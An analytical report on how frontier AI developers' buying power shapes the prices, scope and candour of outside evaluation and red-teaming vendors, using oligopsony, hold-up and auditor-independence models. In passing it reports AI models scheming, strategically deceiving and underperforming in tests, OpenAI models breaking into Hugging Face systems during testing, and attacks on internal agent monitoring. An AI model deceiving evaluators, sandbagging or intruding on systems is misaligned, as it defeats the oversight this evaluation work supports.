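# The buying power of frontier AI developers over evaluation and red-teaming vendors

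## Who sells AI evaluation, who buys it and who pays

AI evaluation tests artificial intelligence models to find out what they can do, how they behave and whether their protections work. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta), do much of it themselves. They also use evaluators, which are outside organisations that test a developer's models or safety practices, some for a fee and some for free. An evaluator that sells its testing is a vendor. A commissioned evaluation, paid or unpaid, is one that an evaluator carries out at a developer's request and on agreed terms.

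Evaluation results help the developer decide when and how to release a model. Some are published in the system card, a document released with the model that describes its tests and risks. The developer normally picks the evaluator, agrees the scope and has a say over publication, and an evaluator that loses one developer has only a handful of others to turn to. Economists use the term buyer power when a customer can get better terms because the seller has few alternative customers. How does that power affect vendors' prices, the scope of their work and what they choose to study? Does it make them less willing to publish an adverse finding, a result the developer would prefer to be false or unknown?

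### What evaluators sell

A capability test measures what a model can do when testers try to get the most out of it. The nonprofit METR estimates the longest tasks a model can complete, measured by how long skilled people need for them, and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio has a test of practical virology knowledge. OpenAI used both for GPT-5, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Apollo Research, a London evaluator, also tests whether a model is inclined to scheme (covertly pursue goals its developer did not intend) or to deliberately underperform in a test.

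Red-teaming means testing a model by trying to make it fail or misbehave. A safeguard test is narrower and targets the refusals, filters and monitors that should stop misuse. OpenAI gave biology and cybersecurity testers versions of the model with and without mitigations. Having both versions helps with safeguard tests because testers can tell whether the model is unable to help with an attack or only refuses to.

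Evaluators also review a developer's own evidence. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as possible, to see how far a malicious user could get. Few outsiders have the infrastructure to repeat this test, so OpenAI spent several weeks showing assessors its methods and results. It changed the procedure in response to some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others. METR does similar work on whole risk reports. In March 2026, for example, it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

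The newest service is embedded assessment, in which outside staff work inside the developer with access to internal systems and people. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring of its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In November, OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six staying for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers said the access fell well short of what the company had promised.

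The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, sorts outside assessments by purpose. Some confirm the developer's own tests, some test the same safety claims with different methods, and some add expertise the developer's staff lacks. The distinction matters to readers of system cards. An evaluator that brings its own methods has the best chance of finding something the developer missed. One that supplements the staff designs tests for the developer's internal use, and there may be no public finding to soften.

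### The sellers and their customers

Several sellers are ordinary companies. Irregular specialises in cybersecurity, Gray Swan and Haize Labs in red-teaming, and Goodfire in the inner workings of models. Older descriptions call Apollo Research a nonprofit, but in January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. In *Apollo Research is becoming a PBC*, Apollo Research (2026) explained that demand for its work was growing quickly and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it at scale. It raised venture capital and set up a separate product team to build monitoring tools for AI agents. The team is first approaching companies at the frontier of building or using such agents, so some of the companies Apollo evaluates may also buy its monitoring tools. Apollo has reserved two board seats for directors independent of the company and its funders,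 one of them to be added when the board grows.

METR, SecureBio, Transluce and FAR.AI are nonprofits. Large consultancies such as Accenture and Booz Allen also sell AI testing, and losing one AI developer should hurt them less because they have many clients in other industries. Taxpayers fund the government institutes, mainly the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Governments also support other evaluators. METR lists the UK institute among its funders and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

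Evaluation vendors have few customers. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page lists 16 system cards it has contributed to since August 2024, 12 from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and one from Meta, though these counts don't show how much each company paid. Qualified evaluators are also scarce, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, so a developer that is unhappy with one has few alternatives.

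It is still undecided who will become the accepted evaluators of AI systems. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing groups too closely tied to the top AI companies. Curi also reported that groups were competing for the role while the White House's framework remained voluntary.

### From request to system card

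Terms vary, but published accounts are consistent enough to describe a typical engagement before a model's release. Most of the details here come from OpenAI, which has disclosed the most about its contracts.

1. The developer decides whether to seek an outside test at all, and when. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, stressed in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that companies give access to their private models voluntarily.

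2. It chooses the evaluators and the risks they will examine. For its o3 model, OpenAI named the US and UK institutes, METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs (now Irregular) in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). By September 2026 it had published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

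3. The two sides sign a contract with a non-disclosure agreement, and settle any payment. In one excerpt that OpenAI has published, confidential information includes the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the agreement itself. An outsider who wants to know what an evaluator agreed to therefore depends on OpenAI's permission.

4. The developer decides which version of the model to share, and how much else. It may offer an early checkpoint (a version saved partway through training) or a near-final one, with or without safeguards, with or without the model's written reasoning. OpenAI said that o3's assessors received both early checkpoints and launch candidates. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes a less generous norm: until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release.

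5. It sets the testing window, the time the evaluator has with the model before a decision or release. Some testers told Axios that they now get days where they used to get weeks, and that they often share a single connection with other testers and soon hit its usage limits.

6. The evaluator runs its tests and interprets the results. In an open-ended assessment the methods are its own, and this is where it has the most freedom. It can also refuse to reach a conclusion: Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

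7. The developer receives the findings and decides what to do about them. It can retrain the model, add safeguards, delay the release or go ahead.

8. It writes the system card, including the summary of the outside test. If the evaluator wants to publish a fuller report, OpenAI reviews it for confidentiality and accuracy and must approve it in writing.

The published results of vendor evaluations are usually short. For GPT-5.4, Apollo tested a near-final checkpoint for deception, sabotage and deliberate underperformance. Its published summary of the finding is one sentence, which states that rates were low and comparable to those of two earlier models.

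OpenAI's contract excerpt treats a model's outputs as confidential if the public still cannot use that version on the proposed publication date. An evaluator that saw only an early checkpoint may therefore need permission to discuss its results even after the finished model is on sale. Another excerpt lifts confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but the model will be long out of date by then.

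Developers do not always have this much control. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies received private reports and approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. They could therefore withhold evidence, but METR wrote the public report itself. How much control developers should keep was still in dispute in the autumn of 2026. Reuters found then that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators publish, as Stan (2026) relayed in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*.

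### Fees, access, grants and equity

"Who pays?" has at least four answers, and an evaluator can truthfully deny taking a developer's money while depending on it in another way.

OpenAI offers all its third-party assessors compensation, in cash or as credits for using its models, though some decline it. The company says it never makes payment contingent on results. This rule removes the most obvious incentive to favor the developer, but an evaluator can still worry about the next contract. Buyers and sellers may also disagree about the costs that fees have to cover. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request to build a harder cybersecurity benchmark around serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about a single such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. One frontier company dismissed the problem and suggested that its model could find new flaws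 on the open internet.

Free model access and computing credit are valuable to organisations that run models for days at a time. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, listed free access among the reasons METR was "not immune from conflicting incentives". Early access to an unreleased model matters even more, because a foundation can replace a lost fee but only the developer can give that access.

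Grants come mostly from foundations. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research general support* records a $2,178,700 grant, made before Apollo became a company. But some donors work for the developers. Transluce, a nonprofit, discloses in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 38% of its 2025 revenue came from personal donations by employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, and none from the companies themselves.

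An investor who buys equity in an evaluator gets a share of its future profits and sometimes a say in how it is run. The investor may be a venture fund with no stake in the result of any particular test, or it may be an AI developer. Goodfire, for example, named Anthropic among its investors when it announced its 2025 funding round.

Evaluators have set different limits. The table compares METR's and Transluce's rules with those in FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency* and Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025).

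| Evaluator | Fees from developers | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Takes none | Uses significant free model access; refuses donations from frontier-company employees |
| Transluce | Allows them if disclosed; had done no paid evaluations at the policy's last update | May accept computing credit; accepts employees' donations and discloses their share |
| FAR.AI | Charges market rates where practical, up to 10% of its revenue | Relies on philanthropy |
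| Apollo Research | Generally asks for fair market value | Refuses grants and investments from organisations it evaluates, outside the evaluation contracts |

METR believes that independence means refusing the developer's money, while Apollo argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, as in established industries. FAR.AI adds that free work would subsidize private companies. Both positions seem reasonable.

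[Correction: the last sentence of the paragraph above, beginning "Both positions seem", is a drafting error and should be deleted.]

Evaluators that refuse fees still face criticism over their independence. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many nonprofit evaluators share board members, donors and former employers with the industry, and that much of their money comes from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in catastrophic risks from AI. The overlap is real, but it is unclear which way it would bias a report. Donors who fear catastrophe may welcome alarming results that a developer about to release a product usually would not.

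### Two opposing expectations

Dependence on developers for work may soften evaluators' reports, even if nobody asks for a false result. An evaluator that hopes to be hired again can choose milder wording, accept a narrower scope or let a doubtful case go. Chan told Axios that "you have to stay on their good side." Working inside the developer's offices may add social pressure to the commercial pressure. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called desks inside the company "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

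There are also reasons to expect evaluators to report problems candidly. A favourable report is of little use if nobody believes it, so an evaluator that misses or hides a danger risks its reputation with all future customers. The developer also needs to know what its model will do. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing. A developer that hires evaluators only for reassurance makes more such incidents likely. Unwelcome findings have been published. For example, Apollo Research reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied.

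Both expectations could be right, one about private reports and the other about public ones. A developer that needs the truth has reason to want a candid private report, but that need gives it no reason to want the same candour in public. Reputation can keep public reports accurate only if outsiders eventually learn when one was wrong. That is difficult when the contract is confidential, the tested checkpoint is never released and, as Krywko notes, no agreed standard defines a rigorous audit.

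## What economic theory predicts when a vendor has few customers

Economists have studied both expectations for decades, mainly in research on employers, manufacturers and auditors. Their models of price, investment and reporting apply to AI evaluation with some changes. The figures in the AI examples below are illustrations, not estimates of what developers pay.

### How a few large buyers lower the price

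An oligopsony is a market with few buyers, each large enough to influence the price. Suppose developers together buy 100 weeks of testing at $100,000 a week, and the price has to rise by 0.5% to attract 1% more testing. If a developer that already buys 40 of those weeks buys one more, the price rises by $500 a week, which adds $20,000 to the cost of its original 40 weeks. It therefore buys the extra week only if that week is worth at least about $120,000 to it. For a developer that buys ten weeks, the same price rise adds only $5,000, so it buys an extra week if that week is worth at least about $105,000.

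The markdown is the gap between what the last week is worth to the buyer and what the buyer pays, as a share of the price. Azar and Marinescu (2024), in *Monopsony Power in the Labor Market*, derive it for employers who hire from the same pool of workers. Each buyer's markdown equals its share of purchases divided by the elasticity of supply, which is the percentage by which supply grows when the price rises by 1%:

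markdown = purchase share ÷ elasticity of supply

average markdown = sum of squared purchase shares ÷ elasticity of supply

The average weights each buyer by its purchases. If four developers make 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of purchases, their squared shares add up to 0.3. Dividing by the example's elasticity of 2 gives an average markdown of 15%. This is a percentage of the price paid, so vendors receive about 13% less than the testing is worth.

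The result depends heavily on the elasticity. Azar and Marinescu report that estimates for a whole labour market typically fall between 0.5 and 5. With the same four buyers, those values would give markdowns of 60% and 6%. For AI evaluation, the elasticity depends on how easily testers can find other work. A cut in fees would soon drive away penetration testers, who can go back to working for banks, but specialists in detecting scheming have fewer alternatives.

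Theory predicts less testing as well as lower fees. A large developer keeps the price down by buying less, so vendors sell fewer weeks of testing than they would to many small developers. The lost testing probably matters more to the public than the vendors' lost income.

The formula assumes that buyers decide how much to buy and that all sellers get the same price. If developers instead competed on price for identical services, two would be enough for vendors to be paid the full value of their work, because each developer could win all the vendors by offering slightly more than the other. Azar and Marinescu note that economists generally consider this unrealistic for labour markets. Jobs differ, and a worker who prefers one employer won't leave for a tiny raise. Evaluation contracts differ too, so an evaluator that values deeper access or better publication terms may accept less money from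 a developer that offers them.

Many evaluation contracts have no common price. Bates White, an economic consultancy, distinguishes markets where all purchases take place at one price from those where each buyer and seller negotiate their own terms. In the second kind, buyer power is a form of bargaining power and depends on how good each side's alternatives are. The oligopsony formula therefore fits standard work, such as hourly red-teaming, better than it fits a custom assessment for one developer.

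### Why a vendor may not build what only one developer can use

Hold-up is a buyer's ability to renegotiate after the seller has made an investment of little use to anyone else. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives the classic example. The owner of a printing press leases it to a publisher for $5,500 a day, which just covers $4,000 in fixed costs and $1,500 in running costs. The next-best customer would pay $3,500. Once the press is in place, the publisher can cut its offer to just over $3,500 and the owner will still print its pages, because no other customer would pay more. The publisher can therefore take almost $2,000 a day from the owner, even if many firms originally competed to supply the press.

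The money at risk is part of a quasi-rent, which is the amount by which a client's fees exceed the costs the vendor would save by losing that client. Klein and colleagues also subtract what the press could earn elsewhere. A quasi-rent is different from a profit, so the press owner can lose a lot despite making no profit at $5,500 a day.

Now suppose that a test environment costs a vendor $3 million to build and is worth $5 million to one developer. The two sides negotiate the price after the vendor has built it, and they split the gain from a deal equally. If the vendor could sell the environment elsewhere for $1 million, the gain is $4 million. The vendor receives $1 million plus half of that gain, or $3 million, which just covers its costs. If the environment is worthless to anyone else, the vendor receives $2.5 million and loses $500,000. A vendor that foresees this loss will not build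 the environment, even though it is worth $2 million more than it costs.

If the two sides bargain as equals, the vendor gets the average of what the environment is worth to the developer and what it is worth elsewhere. A vendor that gets only a quarter of the gain would receive $2 million even with the $1 million alternative, and it wouldn't build the environment either.

The cost in this example is plausible. At the prices Chris Canal of EquiStamp gave for unpublished software flaws, thirty of them could cost $3 million. The vendor might be able to sell those flaws to other buyers, but an environment that copies one developer's internal tools would be worth very little to anyone else. Hold-up should therefore discourage tests of a particular developer's systems more than tests that work on any model.

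Vendors can and do sign contracts to fix the price in advance, but contracts leave things out. *That Great Klein (1996) Paper* (Peter Klein, 2009) summarises Benjamin Klein's later explanation that even farsighted parties leave gaps on purpose, because closing every gap would cost more than it is worth. Oliver Williamson had put more weight on people's limited ability to foresee and plan. In his account, as Halonen-Akatwijuka (2016) describes it, investors might make such specialised investments only inside a firm, where no separate buyer can renegotiate.

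Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart turned the argument into a formal model in 1986. Hart explained in his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), that their key question was who decides matters the contract doesn't cover, and their answer was the owner of the asset. His example is a power plant that locates next to a coal mine and signs a long contract for coal. Years later, the plant needs coal with little ash, which the contract never mentioned. The mine's owner decides what to dig up and can charge heavily for the better coal. The plant's owner, expecting this, may build somewhere less convenient instead.

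The developer owns the most important asset in AI evaluation, the model. If the contract does not specify which checkpoint the evaluator gets, how many queries it may run or whether it can read the model's reasoning, the developer decides. So a developer can take advantage of a committed vendor without changing the fee, by shortening the testing window or narrowing access. The vendor will often find it better to continue than to walk away.

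Hart also describes a remedy in which the buyer pays for part of the investment in advance, provided a contract can specify that investment. In the example with no outside buyer, an advance of $500,000 would let the vendor break even, and the developer would still gain $2 million. This works for things a contract can describe, such as an environment with a certain number of tasks, but less well for the tester's ingenuity or persistence, which may matter more in a search for hidden dangers.

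The other remedy is a merger. Klein and colleagues expected that when one asset depends heavily on another, the same party will tend to own both. In Hart's model, a merger also has a drawback. If the power plant buys the mine, the mine's manager needs the new owner's permission to try out ideas and so has less reason to develop them. The drawback is much greater for an evaluator, because once the developer owns it, it is no longer an outside evaluator. A merger would therefore defeat the purpose of hiring one, even though it works for printing presses and coal mines.

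### When honesty pays

Quasi-rents also give a vendor something to lose when it reports bad news. *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) is the usual starting point for this argument, and *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) explains the mechanism. An auditor has to learn a new client's business, so the first audit costs more than later ones. Firms competing for a new client bid less than the first audit will cost them and expect to recover the loss on later audits, when the client brings in more than it costs to serve. If the client leaves early, the auditor never recovers that loss, which gives the client leverage over the auditor.

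DeAngelo argued that the auditor's other clients, by contrast, give it a reason to stay independent. If the auditor hides a problem to please one client and is found out, it may lose the others, so the quasi-rents it earns from them act as a bond against cheating. Auditors with many clients have more to lose, so DeAngelo expected large firms to be more independent.

A simple version of the argument needs four quantities:

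- *s* is the client's share of the vendor's total quasi-rents.
- *d* is the added chance of losing that client after an honest adverse report.
- *p* is the chance that outsiders discover a suppressed finding.
- *k* is the share of the vendor's other business that it then loses.

An honest report has an expected cost of *d* × *s*. Suppression has an expected cost of *p* × *k* × (1 − *s*), because the vendor puts its other business at risk. Honesty pays when the first cost is smaller than the second, which is true as long as

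*s* < *pk* ÷ (*d* + *pk*)

Suppose an honest adverse report adds a 30% chance of losing the client, suppression has a 20% chance of exposure, and exposure costs the vendor half of its other business. The limit is then 0.1 ÷ 0.4, or 25%. For a vendor with $10 million in quasi-rents, a client that accounts for $2.5 million is at the limit, since honesty and suppression each have an expected cost of $750,000. With a $4 million client, the expected cost is $1.2 million for honesty and $600,000 for suppression. With a $1 million client, it is $300,000 for honesty and $900,000 for suppression.

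The limit depends heavily on the chance of exposure, and drops to about 14% if that chance falls from 20% to 10%. A vendor with equal-sized clients would then need at least eight to stay below the limit, and there may not be eight frontier developers to sell to. Confidential contracts and unreleased checkpoints keep the chance of exposure low. The value of *d* depends partly on whether the developer can replace the vendor with a more lenient one, a practice known as opinion shopping.

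The economic model can apply to evaluators that take no fees, such as METR, because they can still lose access to unreleased models. In that case, *s* would be the developer's share of everything the evaluator needs to do its work.

Even a vendor with many clients may have little reason to be honest if those clients also want lenient reports. In *An Economic Analysis of Auditor Independence*, Antle, Griffin and colleagues (1997) argue, more optimistically, that honest clients want independent auditors, so a firm that gives in to one client endangers its income from all of them. They wrote the report for the American accountants' professional body, which had an interest in that conclusion. But suppose that 60% of the vendor's other business comes from clients who would be happy with a lenient evaluator. Those clients stay when they learn about the suppression, so exposure costs the vendor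 20% of its other business instead of 50%, and the limit falls from 25% to about 12%.

Those clients may also dislike the honest report because it suggests they could be next. If it makes each of them 5% more likely to leave, the limit falls to about 3%. At 10%, honest reporting loses the vendor money however small the client is. Adding more developers as customers does not solve this problem if they all want mild reports. The vendor needs some customers who lose out when a report is too mild, as an insurer might.

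Investors and lenders rely on audited accounts, so auditors have a better-established audience for accurate reports than AI evaluators do. Some evidence suggests that an auditor's reputation also matters to its other clients. The University of Michigan's *Companies flee audit firms who lose big clients* describes research finding that after an audit firm lost an industry leader that wanted a better audit, other companies in that industry became 36% more likely to dismiss the firm within two years. It is unclear whether AI developers would react the same way to an evaluator that had been too lenient with a competitor.

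The 25% figure has two other weaknesses. Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had shown that auditors' costs fall much as they get to know a client. In AI evaluation, some knowledge lasts, such as how to work with a developer's internal systems, but a new model can make last year's tests useless. The calculation also leaves out lawsuits. Antle and colleagues report that judgments, settlements and legal defence cost the six largest American accounting firms 19.4% of their accounting and auditing revenue in 1993, before insurance. In the example with the $4 million client, a $3 million legal bill after exposure would make honesty and suppression equally costly.

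In the model, exposure is also equally likely and equally damaging for every client. Francis and J. Kenneth Reynolds (2000) pointed out that a failed audit of a large, well-known client does more harm to the auditor's reputation and leads to larger lawsuits. Large clients could therefore get stricter reports, as the two found for big American audit firms. For the $4 million client above, honesty would break even at a 40% chance of exposure instead of 20%. That is plausible for a famous AI model that millions of people will use, but less so for an internal system that the public never sees.

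Dependence on a few clients can also be concentrated in one part of a large firm. In Reynolds and Francis's data, each client of a large audit firm accounted for less than 0.2% of the client sales the firm audited nationwide, but the average client accounted for about 8% of the sales audited by its local office. Similarly, a consultancy such as Accenture might have thousands of clients while its AI testing team relies on two. If the team's jobs and bonuses depend on those two, the firm's size offers less protection than DeAngelo's argument suggests.

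Arruñada (1999), in *The Provision of Non-Audit Services by Auditors*, considered client diversification the crucial variable. Above a certain level of diversification, he argued, a valuable client makes the auditor more careful to protect all the others. Several countries at the time limited the share of an audit firm's income that could come from one client, with limits ranging from 10% for listed companies in Britain and Ireland to 50% in Germany. Arruñada preferred to make firms disclose their concentration, because the right limit differs from firm to firm. The formula is consistent with his reasoning, since the limit changes with each input, but disclosure helps only if somebody acts on it.

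In the reporting model, hold-up can also make a vendor more candid. A developer that bargains the fee down to the vendor's running costs leaves it no quasi-rent, so the vendor has little to lose by being honest. A developer that wants a grateful evaluator therefore has a reason to pay generously. High fees from a single client may reduce candour, even though low fees discourage investment in new tests.

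### What gives vendors power of their own

In the examples so far, the developer has the stronger position, mostly because of the debatable assumption that vendors have few alternatives and developers have many.

Skilled evaluators are scarce and may become scarcer. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) argues that a test question is most useful when its difficulty is near the limit of the best models' abilities. As models improve, easy questions no longer distinguish between them, and only a small group of experts can write replacements. In the paper's economic model, the cost of a new question rises faster and faster as questions get harder. If the paper is right, developers will need the best evaluators more with each generation of models.

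Scarcity raises evaluators' fees, but they could still receive far less than their work is worth to developers. In the oligopsony formula, a supply that cannot grow has a low elasticity and therefore a large markdown. Evaluators would also lose the advantage of scarcity if models learned to write the hard tests themselves. The frontier company that told Canal its model could find new software flaws seemed to expect this.

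Competition between developers would help vendors more directly. In the hold-up example, a vendor with no other customer got $2.5 million for its test environment. If a second developer could use the environment and valued it at $4 million, the vendor would get $4.5 million from the first. The vendor would get this higher price only if the environment worked for both developers and the contract allowed the vendor to reuse it. A contract that treats the vendor's own work product as confidential, as one of OpenAI's published excerpts does, could make reuse harder.

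When clients bid against each other for a vendor's best people, the vendor can end up with more reason to be lenient with the highest bidder. Suppose a vendor has four clients, each worth $2.5 million in quasi-rents. If one client doubles that amount to secure the best people, its share of the vendor's quasi-rents rises from 25% to 40%. The vendor earns more, but it also has more to lose if that client leaves.

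Vendors can sometimes use deadlines against developers. Klein and colleagues noted that the press owner could also hold up the publisher, by claiming a breakdown or threatening to pull out when no other press was available. They suggested that this is why newspapers, which must come out every day, generally own their presses while book publishers generally don't. An evaluator with the only suitable test a week before a launch is in a somewhat similar position, but a developer can usually release a model without an outside test, whereas a newspaper can't appear without being printed. The threat is serious only if the developer has promised the test to someone, or a customer or regulator insists on it. Developers can also protect themselves as newspapers do, by keeping urgent work in-house.

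Developers need accurate warnings themselves, so they are less likely to drop a vendor for giving one. If an honest adverse report adds a 10% chance of losing the client instead of 30%, the limit on the client's share in the reporting example rises from 25% to 50%. If an honest adverse report makes the developer more likely to come back, honesty is more profitable whatever the client's share. This argument is stronger for private reports than for public ones. Similarly, in accounting, Antle and colleagues observed that managers and auditors both want accurate accounts, but that managers would almost always rather report an income of $2 billion than $1 billion.

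Finally, many evaluators care about more than money. In the example with the $4 million client, suppression saved the vendor $600,000 compared with honesty, but the vendor would lose more than that if several of its best researchers resigned over it. Professional norms can help evaluators resist pressure to suppress findings. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that outside evaluators have proposed minimum conditions for independent work, including rules on access, on pay that depends on results and on when to withdraw from an evaluation.

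A sense of mission makes an evaluator hard to silence, but it is less useful in negotiating fees or access. Evaluators who believe the work is important will often do it for less, and developers know this and can underpay them. Evaluators may also accept a short testing window because they think a rushed test is better than none.

*Welfare Effects of Buyer and Seller Power* (Demirer and Rubens, 2025) finds that whether buyer power or seller power distorts a market depends mainly on how strongly supply and demand respond to price. For evaluation, the practical question is which side can more easily do without the other. That currently seems to be the developer, because it can test its own model or skip the outside test.

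### Which facts would tell the models apart

Vendors can earn high fees and still be subject to buyer power. Azar and Marinescu make this point about wages, which can rise in a concentrated market if the dominant employer becomes more productive. The relevant measure is the gap between the fee and the value of the work, but outsiders can rarely observe that value. Changes in fees over time are easier to interpret, as are comparisons between vendors or between kinds of test.

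A shortage of good tests also has more than one possible cause. Hold-up would make vendors avoid tests that only one developer can use. Esposito and Zhang describe a different problem, in which a private producer pays the full cost of a good benchmark but captures only part of its value to society. That would lead to too few tests that everyone can use, even if vendors had plenty of customers.

| Observation | Most likely explanation |
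|---|---|
| When a new large buyer arrives, fees rise even for vendors that do not work for it | Oligopsony had been keeping prices down |
| Fees or access shrink after a vendor has built something for one developer | Hold-up |
| Vendors build general tests but few for a particular developer's systems | Hold-up |
| Even widely useful tests are in short supply | Producers capture too little of the value |
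| A vendor's first contract is cheap and later ones are more profitable | The client has become a source of quasi-rents |
| With similar private findings, a vendor's public reports are milder for its largest clients | Dependence on those clients |
| With similar private findings, its public reports are stricter for its largest clients | Protection of its reputation |
| Vendors turn down work and win better publication terms | Vendors have bargaining power |

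None of these facts would be conclusive on its own. For example, fees also rise when the work gets harder, and a nonprofit may do its first evaluation for free on principle rather than to win a client.

The two rows on reports are the hardest to check. A report may be mild because the model is safe, and a developer that buys a lot of testing may also be more careful. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to compare what the evaluator told the developer privately with what the public could read. Estimating *d* would also require knowing which evaluators the developer hired again.

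## What public records reveal about vendors' dependence on a few customers

No evaluation vendor appears to publish its revenue by customer. American and international accounting standards require listed companies to report when a single customer brings in 10% or more of their revenue, although they can leave out the customer's name. Irregular, Gray Swan, Haize Labs and Apollo Research are private, so the rule doesn't apply to them. Accenture and Booz Allen are listed, but they are so large that a single AI developer is unlikely to account for 10% of their revenue.

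Outsiders have to use indirect evidence to estimate a vendor's revenue concentration, meaning the share of its income that comes from its largest customers. Vendors announce funding rounds and name customers, developers credit testers in system cards, American nonprofits file tax returns, and governments register contracts. These sources cover different parts of a vendor's income, and some may not reflect any income at all.

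### What Irregular has disclosed

In September 2025, Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, announced that it had raised $80 million and reached "millions in annual revenue" (Irregular, 2025). Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026) relayed CNBC's report that investors valued the company at $450 million at the time. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular* also mentions millions in revenue, but Sequoia co-led the funding round, so this is hardly independent confirmation.

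Revenue in the "millions" probably means somewhere between $2 million and $10 million. At $5 million, the valuation would be 90 times revenue, which makes sense only if investors expect much larger sales later. Irregular's founders told CTech (2026) that they want to build the next Palo Alto Networks or CrowdStrike, cybersecurity companies that sell to thousands of businesses. To grow that large, Irregular would need frontier developers to spend far more on its services, or many customers who are not frontier developers.

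The founders also told CTech that Irregular signed "several seven-figure contracts" in 2025 and became profitable as a result, "almost by accident". CTech's *The Israeli startup testing the limits of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's models* describes them as contracts with AI labs. This is the clearest public sign that developers' fees matter to Irregular's finances, since the company seems to owe its profit to a handful of deals. The founders didn't give the contracts' number, length or exact size, so each client's share of revenue is unclear. If Irregular's revenue was $5 million in 2025, a contract worth at least $1 million would have provided at least 20% of it, provided the company earned the whole fee that year. A three-year contract signed in November would have added very little to that year's revenue.

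Because Irregular was profitable, its income must have exceeded its costs, which gives a rough lower limit. If it had 30 employees in 2025 and each cost $200,000, its income was more than $6 million. Both inputs are guesses, and published counts of its staff for 2026 range from about 35 to 50. Some of the income may have come from philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *Pattern Labs — Technological Risk Mitigation* (2024) records a grant of $6.8 million over two years, or about $3.4 million a year. If Irregular counted the grant as income, customers needed to supply only about $2.6 million of the $6 million.

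The $80 million in venture capital makes Irregular less dependent on its customers for now. If 50 employees cost $15 million a year, the money would last more than five years without any sales. However, investors who bought in at a $450 million valuation want the company to become worth more, and that growth has to come from customers. The founders said they decided to raise capital after Anthropic executives told them they were "worth the two hours a week that we spend with you". Losing Anthropic would not bankrupt Irregular, but it could make the next funding round much harder.

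### Named customers and credited testers

A developer's logo on a vendor's website doesn't prove that the developer paid. Irregular's founders approached AI companies in 2023, asked which security problems they couldn't solve and offered to work on them for free. The founders say this is how they came to work with OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of their early contacts later became senior decision-makers, and large contracts followed. So a list of the developers Irregular worked with in its first year could have included some that paid nothing.

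Customer lists can also be incomplete. In 2026 CTech named Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the British government as organisations that work with Irregular. Meta was not on the list, but in August it disclosed a security incident in one of Irregular's tests. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular would not say whether the same flaw had affected other clients. Irregular may have other customers that have not been publicly named.

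System-card credits have a similar weakness. Irregular's announcement cited its credits in OpenAI's system cards for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5, all from 2025. In Globes' *Israel's Irregular at center of tech giants' hacking storm* (2026), Irregular's chief technology officer, Omer Nevo, said that in the past year "Google and OpenAI have become our clients". Taken literally, this means OpenAI credited Irregular's work before becoming its client. Nevo may have been speaking loosely, since Irregular had called OpenAI a partner a year earlier.

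The evidence of payment is more direct for Haize Labs. Its chief executive, Leonard Tang, said in Sherwood News' *The crash test dummies for new AI models* that OpenAI paid the company for red-teaming, and that Anthropic was also a customer. Tang gave no amounts, so we can't tell how much of Haize Labs' revenue came from the two developers. In the same article, he said that models need a tester "totally divorced from any sort of conflict of interest". Unlike METR, Tang evidently thought a tester could meet that standard while taking a developer's fee.

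Sherwood News also found that OpenAI pays the individual experts it recruits for red-teaming, though some decline the money. OpenAI lists the people and organisations that took part, but its lists don't show who accepted a fee.

Counting credits can misstate how much a vendor depends on one customer, because the fee per credit can vary. Apollo Research lists 16 system cards, of which 12 are OpenAI's, three are Anthropic's and one is Meta's. If each credit had brought in the same fee, OpenAI's share of Apollo's system-card income would be 75%, and the sum of squared shares would be about 0.60. But if, hypothetically, OpenAI had paid $100,000 for each of its 12 evaluations, Anthropic $1 million for each of its three and Meta nothing, Anthropic would account for 71% of the income and OpenAI for 29%. Fees could differ because a short test of one behaviour and a long investigation can each earn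 a single credit.

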